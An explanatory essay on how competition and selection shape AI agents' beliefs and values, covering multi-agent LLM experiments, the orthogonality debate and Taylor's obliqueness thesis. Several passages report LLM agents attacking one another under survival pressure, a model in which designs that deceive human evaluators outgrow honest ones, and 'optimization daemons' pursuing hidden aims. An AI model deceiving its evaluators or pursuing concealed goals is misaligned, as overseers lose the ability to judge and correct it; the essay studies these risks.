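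Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help cooperation because some consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If half the population is concerned for the group, one in 16 random groups of four will contain only such agents, but a random group of 64 almost never will.

Retaliation is also less precise in large groups. In a two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating harms only the player that cheated it. Agents in the larger games saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones, so withholding cooperation harmed everyone. This probably explains much of the contrast with Zúñiga Bolívar's results, though the two studies also used different selection methods.

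This experiment comes closer than the others to selection on values, because the simulated people copied goals for their agents. In large groups, competition clearly favoured one goal over the other. But the models never changed, and the simulated people cared only about earnings. Real users might keep an agent that shares their concern for others even if it earns less. The exact results depend on how strongly people respond to differences in earnings, but larger groups remained riskier when the researchers varied this.

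In one case, competition barely favored one assigned goal over the other. When groups of four harvested a shared resource, the group-minded form of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ended with 43% of the population and the selfish form with 41%. In separate tests, small groups of Gemini agents had preserved the resource fairly well whatever their mix of attitudes. The two goals probably coexisted because neither gave agents a large enough advantage in that setting to displace the other.

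Some simulations let agents attack one another. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents faced moderate pressure to survive, but disappeared when all agents survived and competed for mates instead. The agents had no instructions about how to behave and no further training, so their aggression came from what the model had already learned, and changing the kind of competition changed their behaviour without requiring new values. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash became aggressive when agents competed for energy in a limited population.

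### When deceiving the evaluator pays

These experiments are too short to show where selection would lead if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models that process as a branching tree of designs and defines a design's fitness as the computing power people give it to produce successors.

In this model, a design's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose design A and all its descendants have a fitness of 3, while design B has a fitness of 2 but its descendants have a fitness of 4. A's line is ahead by 3 to 2 after one generation, but B's is ahead by 32 to 27 after three. People who look only at current performance could therefore misjudge which design will dominate.

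Average fitness doesn't have to rise, because an AI might design worse successors. But the paper proves that fitness approaches the highest level any design can reach, if that level is finite and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies.

If fitness is the sum of real ability and success at deceiving human evaluators, selection favours both. An honest design might score 8 for ability, while a deceptive one scores 7 for ability and 3 for deception. If both start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, the deceptive line grows 1.25 times as fast in each generation and is about 87 times as large after 20 generations, despite being less able.

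This result assumes that deception earns computing power, and the paper doesn't estimate how often real evaluators would be deceived. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the possibility that they might change how they design successors in response to what people do. The paper suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for winning over a human judge, but an AI might still cheat on the task. Many things people want from AI, such as tact or good advice, are also hard to score objectively.

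*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates developers repeatedly testing AI systems and building the next generation from those that score well. Each simulated system is a collection of abstract "beliefs" rather than a language model, and each belief affects the test score and, separately, the world. Harmful beliefs that scored well could become permanent, even when test scores were a fairly good guide to real effects. Improving the evaluators' judgment reduced the number of harmful beliefs but also lowered test scores. The best results came from combining better judgment with regularly updated tests and a supply of new variants.

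Eicher chose how closely test scores would match real effects in the simulation, so its results don't show how well actual alignment tests work. The simulated "beliefs" could equally represent goals or habits, because selection depends only on their effect on the score.

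## Can selection act on beliefs without acting on values?

Eicher's simulation didn't separate beliefs from goals, and competition may be unable to separate them in real agents either. An agent's conduct depends on both its beliefs and its values, so a process that selects agents by their conduct might change either or both.

### Orthogonal, diagonal and oblique

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry setting out the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The familiar weak version is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can have any kind of goal. The strong version is that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond computing how to achieve its goal. If aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their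 own sake shouldn't either.

The philosopher Nick Land takes nearly the opposite view. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes Land's description of orthogonality as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they direct it from outside. Land thinks the only final goals that matter are the drives Omohundro described, and that the greatest of these is the drive to become more intelligent. He expects an AI that cultivates its own intelligence to beat any AI held back by an outside goal.

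*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) restates this as a claim about selection. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves in rich environments, goals have an advantage if they involve gaining intelligence, keeping options open and expanding one's world model. But the stamp collector's agent can do all these things as a means to more stamps. Land therefore needs cases where an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake would act differently. He suggests one in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Agents that refuse such upgrades could fall behind, but selection would then favour agents that don't mind losing their goals, not agents whose goal is intelligence.

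In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejected both positions. She used the name "diagonality" for the idea that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases, and proposed an "obliqueness thesis" instead. In her view, agents don't generally divide into beliefs that converge with better reasoning and values that are unaffected by it. Much of what guides an agent changes as it gets smarter, but doesn't converge to a single point. If she is right, selection for accuracy will usually change values as well.

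One of her arguments is that simple agents can't have fully coherent preferences, because coherence takes too much computation, while very intelligent agents would be under pressure to remove any inconsistency that rivals could exploit. Intelligence and values are therefore related, contrary to the strong version of orthogonality. This is correct, but it leaves values largely open, because two coherent agents can still want opposite things.

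### Exchanging probability for utility

Taylor's argument from duality goes further, because it implies that an agent's choices don't determine which part of it is belief and which is value. Suppose an agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

The sum runs over all the possible worlds w. P(w) is the probability the agent gives to w, and U(a, w) is how much it values the result of doing a in w. Now take any fact e that the agent can't influence, such as whether the coming year will be wet, and give another agent these beliefs and values:

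P′(w) = 2 × P(w) / Z if e holds in w, and P(w) / Z if it doesn't

U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / 2 if e holds in w, and U(a, w) if it doesn't

Here Z is 1 + P(e), which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Where e holds, the doubling and the halving cancel, so

Σ P′(w) × U′(a, w) = (1/Z) × Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

Since Z is the same for every action, the two agents rank all actions identically and always make the same choices, although one of them thinks e is more likely and cares less about what happens if e is true. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a general version in which each state of the world has its own multiplier, and notes that the economist Edi Karni often makes the same point.

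The exchange works only if utility can depend on the state of the world, because a dollar has to be worth half as much to the new agent when e holds. If both agents had to value a dollar equally in every state, their bets would reveal which of them thought e more likely.

Financial traders routinely treat differences in value as differences in probability, according to a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a market crash at 4%, but a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a crash as otherwise. A contract that pays a dollar in a crash will cost about 5.9 cents. Traders can price it by pretending the chance is 5.9% and a dollar is always worth the same.

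Taylor argues that if intelligence changes beliefs, and beliefs are interchangeable with values, we shouldn't expect intelligence to leave values unchanged. She considers this weaker than her argument from coherence. An obvious objection is that two descriptions of an agent can predict the same choices even though only one of them fits what is going on inside it.

### What Mr Smith's bets reveal

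Economists had found this problem long before, when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that a person's choices, if they satisfy certain conditions, can be represented by a single set of probabilities and a scale of values that is the same in every state of the world. Robert Aumann later sent him a difficult case, which Baccelli develops in several versions.

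Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, but he would enjoy money only half as much without her. He will therefore pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she survives. His choices meet all of Savage's conditions, but Savage's method of inferring beliefs from choices would put his estimate of her chances at two-thirds. If he wouldn't care about money at all after her death, he would pay almost a dollar, and the method would imply that he was certain she would live.

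Savage replied that such cases describe the outcomes too briefly, because Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes like "$50 and the operation has failed", not between sums of money. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible options, including one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation kills his wife. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* notes that Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids the split by assigning both probability and desirability to whole possible worlds. The essay warns that Savage's separate "consequences" make it easy to overlook how many things people care about.

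Baccelli prefers a solution by Karni and David Schmeidler. They would ask Mr Smith to compare lotteries over complete outcomes, with the chance of his wife's survival stated in each lottery. He can answer without using his own estimate of her chances, so his answers show only how much he values money in each case. Dividing that out of his bets leaves his real belief, 50%. But the method relies on hypothetical preferences, because he could never actually face these choices. Developers could put such questions to a language model, but Khan and colleagues' results suggest that its answers might depend on the phrasing.

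Some economists have instead stopped trying to separate probability from utility, and work with their product in each state. Baccelli rejects this because he wants to identify beliefs. But the product is often enough to predict selection in a fixed environment, since it determines what an agent does.

### When a value costs as much as an error

Suppose malaria is worse in wet years, so the charity's agent values money 1.5 times as much when a year is wet. It correctly believes that half of all years are. Each year it divides all its wealth between a contract that pays if the year is wet and one that pays if it is dry. It has logarithmic payoffs and considers only its wealth at the end of the year. If it puts a share f on wet, it maximises

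0.5 × 1.5 × log f + 0.5 × log(1 − f)

Contract prices add a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The best share is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 60%. An agent that valued money equally in all years but wrongly believed that 60% of years were wet would divide its wealth the same way.

If both agents reinvest everything, they will always be equally rich. Suppose the contracts cost 50 cents each and the collector's agent, which has the right belief and no special interest in wet years, puts half its wealth on each. The other two agents' wealth will then halve relative to the collector's about every 34 years, even though the charity's agent also has exactly the right beliefs. If 60% of years were wet, its concern about malaria would make up for a mistaken belief that only half were.

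An observer could tell the two explanations apart by how the agent responds to experience. An agent with a false belief that was open to evidence would notice after a thousand years that only about 500 had been wet, and reduce its stake towards half. The charity's agent would keep staking 60%, because the record gives it no reason to care less about malaria. But the observer still couldn't distinguish the charity's agent from one that ignored the record and always expected too much rain.

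This example depends on the agent's short horizon. In the long-run market model, traders plan what they will consume in every future year, and their concern for wet years changes the condition for the best plan to

β^t × p × v × u′(c) = m × price

where v is 1.5 if year t is wet and 1 if it is dry. The probability p of a history is a product of t yearly probabilities, so a false belief about wet years affects it t times. The weight v appears only once. After taking the logarithm and dividing by t, it contributes at most 0.405 / t, which shrinks to nothing. The survival index therefore stays the same, and survival still depends on patience and accurate belief.

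Suppose the charity's agent has a discount factor of 0.95 and plans ahead forever. It now puts only 50.5% on wet. It then spends about 5.9% of its wealth on nets in a wet year and about 4% in a dry year. It wins slightly more in wet years but spends all of the difference, so in either case it has 95% of its earlier wealth left to invest, exactly as much as a trader with the same belief and no interest in the weather.

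So selection can act on beliefs without acting on this value, even though the two are interchangeable in a single choice. But selection also acts on the value if it compounds as beliefs do. Suppose each wet year spreads mosquitoes to new land, and the agent cares 1.2 times as much about everything it consumes from then on. After each dry year it cares 0.8 times as much. The weight is then also a product of t factors. Multiplying the agent's 0.5 belief in each kind of year by 1.2 and 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent has the same survival index as one that believes 60% of years are wet. Whether competition affects a value as it would a false belief therefore depends on how far ahead the agent plans and whether the value compounds over time.

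### Dividing an agent from the outside

All these agents are assumed to maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, their behaviour reveals even less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An agent that buys malaria nets might want to prevent malaria and be good at planning, want to spread malaria and be consistently terrible at planning, or want nothing and buy nets by reflex. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what it would do in every situation.

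Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what the agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They argue that the reflex explanation is among the simplest, and that reversing both the agent's wants and its planning adds almost nothing to the length. To choose between explanations, an observer has to assume something that behaviour can't show, such as how rational the agent is. Their argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define precisely, but the choice of language seems a poor basis for deciding whether an agent loves or hates malaria.

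Demski's essay shows how strange some of the alternative descriptions are. It builds on work by Jeffrey and by Ethan Bolker. It plots every event on a graph, with the event's probability on one axis and its probability multiplied by its value on the other. Rotating the graph within limits changes the probabilities and values but not the ranking of actions.

In Demski's example, a traveller doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds they are in. The left road leads to a golden city (worth 1) in one world and a swamp (−0.5) in the other. The right road leads to bandits (−1) or a pleasant village (0.5). The left road is worth 0.25 on average and the right −0.25. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller still prefers left. But if the traveller began with no idea which road they would take, the new probabilities make the swamp about 75% likely if they go left, as if their choice affected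 where the road leads. We can rule out such descriptions for an agent that knows its choices don't have this effect. But this doesn't rule out Taylor's exchange, which changes the probability of e by the same amount whatever the agent does.

An agent may still have a definite goal even if nobody could identify it by watching the agent, so Armstrong does not contradict himself when he defends a version of the orthogonality thesis. Engineers can also design a system to keep its goals separate from its beliefs. If a trading system keeps its objective in a line of code and its forecasts in a separate network, its owner can replace the network every month without changing the objective.

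A neural network that learns everything together has no such guaranteed boundary. Taylor thinks the human brain doesn't either, since reflection and conversation change what people want as well as what they believe. She also warns that a boundary can fail when the forecasting part searches through many programs. The search may find what she calls an optimization daemon, a program with its own aims that predicts well and uses the resulting influence to pursue them. Selecting for accurate forecasts would then promote that program's values. Some defenders of orthogonality expect designers to find safeguards against these programs, but until a system has them, its owner cannot safely assume that better forecasts will leave its goals unchanged.

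### Beliefs that no proof can settle

Some beliefs resemble values in that no evidence will ever settle them. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind, if rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some statements that nobody can prove or refute from those axioms. Taylor considers what happens to such undecidable statements in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method runs a betting market in which computer programs trade, a theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and the prices serve as the probabilities. Logical induction needs far too much computation to be practical, but Taylor regards it as one of the best theoretical models of a reasoner with limited resources.

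The probabilities of undecidable statements can settle at different values in different versions of the market. This counts against Land's position, because unlimited reasoning doesn't bring all reasoners to the same view. But reasoning still affects these probabilities. Suppose S and T are both undecidable, the market gives S a probability of 0.7 and T a probability of 0.4, and the prover then shows that S implies T. A trader can sell a contract on S for 70 cents and buy one on T for 40. If S is true, T is too, and the payouts cancel. If S is false, the trader owes nothing. The trader keeps at least 30 cents either way, so traders will push the prices together until S no longer costs more than T.

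Nobody can tell in advance which statements are undecidable, so a designer can't label them as the value part and protect them from further reasoning. Taylor adds that if the market's language included a symbol for how good an outcome is, the market's judgments about goodness would shift in the same way.

A defender of orthogonality can answer that a designer doesn't have to put the goal inside the market. The collector's agent could have a fixed rule for counting stamps and use logical induction only to predict the count. Agents will have trouble pursuing a goal that depends on an undecidable statement, but Yudkowsky's strong version already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute. This reply works well for goals that someone can write down, but it doesn't help much with a model that acquires its goals in training, because nobody has decided which of its judgments to protect.

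### Goals that outlive their concepts

*Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals*, an essay on the website LessWrong, starts from a simpler way that goals depend on knowledge. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. The essay distinguishes the goals that an agent represents in its own world model from its "revealed" goal, which is whatever its behaviour tends to preserve or spread. For example, an animal represents goals such as finding food, but its revealed goal is to spread its genes. The essay argues that selection shapes the world model and the represented goals together, as parts of one system that serves the revealed goal.

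A commenter replies that the worm is not a counterexample to orthogonality, because the difficulty of a goal includes the difficulty of its concepts. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the essay's point that competition rewarding richer world models also produces agents that can want more things.

Taylor worries about agents that discover that the concepts in their goals don't fit the world. Suppose an agent wants bells on two planets, ten light years apart, to ring at the same moment. It then learns from relativity that observers can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous. Bells that ring together by the planets' clocks would ring about a year apart for someone travelling between the planets at a tenth of the speed of light. The agent could decide to go by the planets' clocks, but no fact of physics makes that the right interpretation of its goal.

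Defenders reply that most goals survive this kind of discovery. A new theory usually agrees with the old one in ordinary conditions, so a collector who learns quantum physics can still recognise a stamp. Researchers have also looked for general ways to translate an old goal into new concepts while preserving as much of its structure as possible. Taylor finds their proposals unsatisfying and doubts that a good one exists. Wei Dai answered that the failures so far are very weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

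Even a good method of translation might allow several translations of the same goal. Two agents could begin with the same goal, learn the same physics and end up wanting slightly different things. Selection for accuracy would then have changed their values without determining the direction of the change. If one translation used fewer resources, further competition might favour the agents that had adopted it.

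### Would moral knowledge change what an agent wants?

If moral realism is true, there are facts about what is good, and an agent with accurate beliefs might discover them. *Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry* points out that many goals people might give an AI, such as improving human wellbeing, refer to properties that need investigation, so an agent can't rationally believe whatever it likes about them. If one agent thinks wellbeing is pleasure and another thinks it is getting what one wants, and there is a fact about what wellbeing is, good reasoning should bring their views closer together.

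This produces agreement only among agents that already care about wellbeing. Their final goal, to promote wellbeing whatever it turns out to be, stays the same, and only their instrumental goals change. An agent that wants paperclips could learn all the same facts and keep making paperclips.

Moral knowledge could change that agent's goal only if it brought motivation with it. Motivational internalism is the view that someone who sincerely judges that cruelty is wrong must have at least some motivation to avoid it. Critics point to people who seem to know what is wrong and don't care. Internalists can reply that such people know only what others call wrong. Even if internalists are right, the motivation might be too weak to matter, and, as Bostrom argued, a machine might plan very well without forming any moral beliefs.

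Taylor's argument doesn't require moral facts. She observes that people who think more about ethics are more likely to accept some unintuitive conclusions, because they notice symmetries between the things they care about. For example, someone may come to care about suffering in distant countries after failing to find a relevant difference from suffering nearby. Defenders of a separation between beliefs and values can reply that this person discovered what a value they already had, such as fairness, implies. It is hard to tell whether the person gained a new value or better understood an old one, because people seldom have a settled list of final goals to check against.

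Competition makes moral knowledge a less promising route to moral motives. No market settles contracts on moral truths, so traders can't profit directly from being right about them. An agent might still discover them as a by-product of reasoning well about other things. But moral beliefs that change what an agent does can lose it money, as honesty can where fraud is profitable. If a trader correctly concludes that a profitable line of business is wrong and gives it up, selection will work against an accurate belief because the belief motivated the trader to quit. A trader that reached the same conclusion but carried on would be at no disadvantage.
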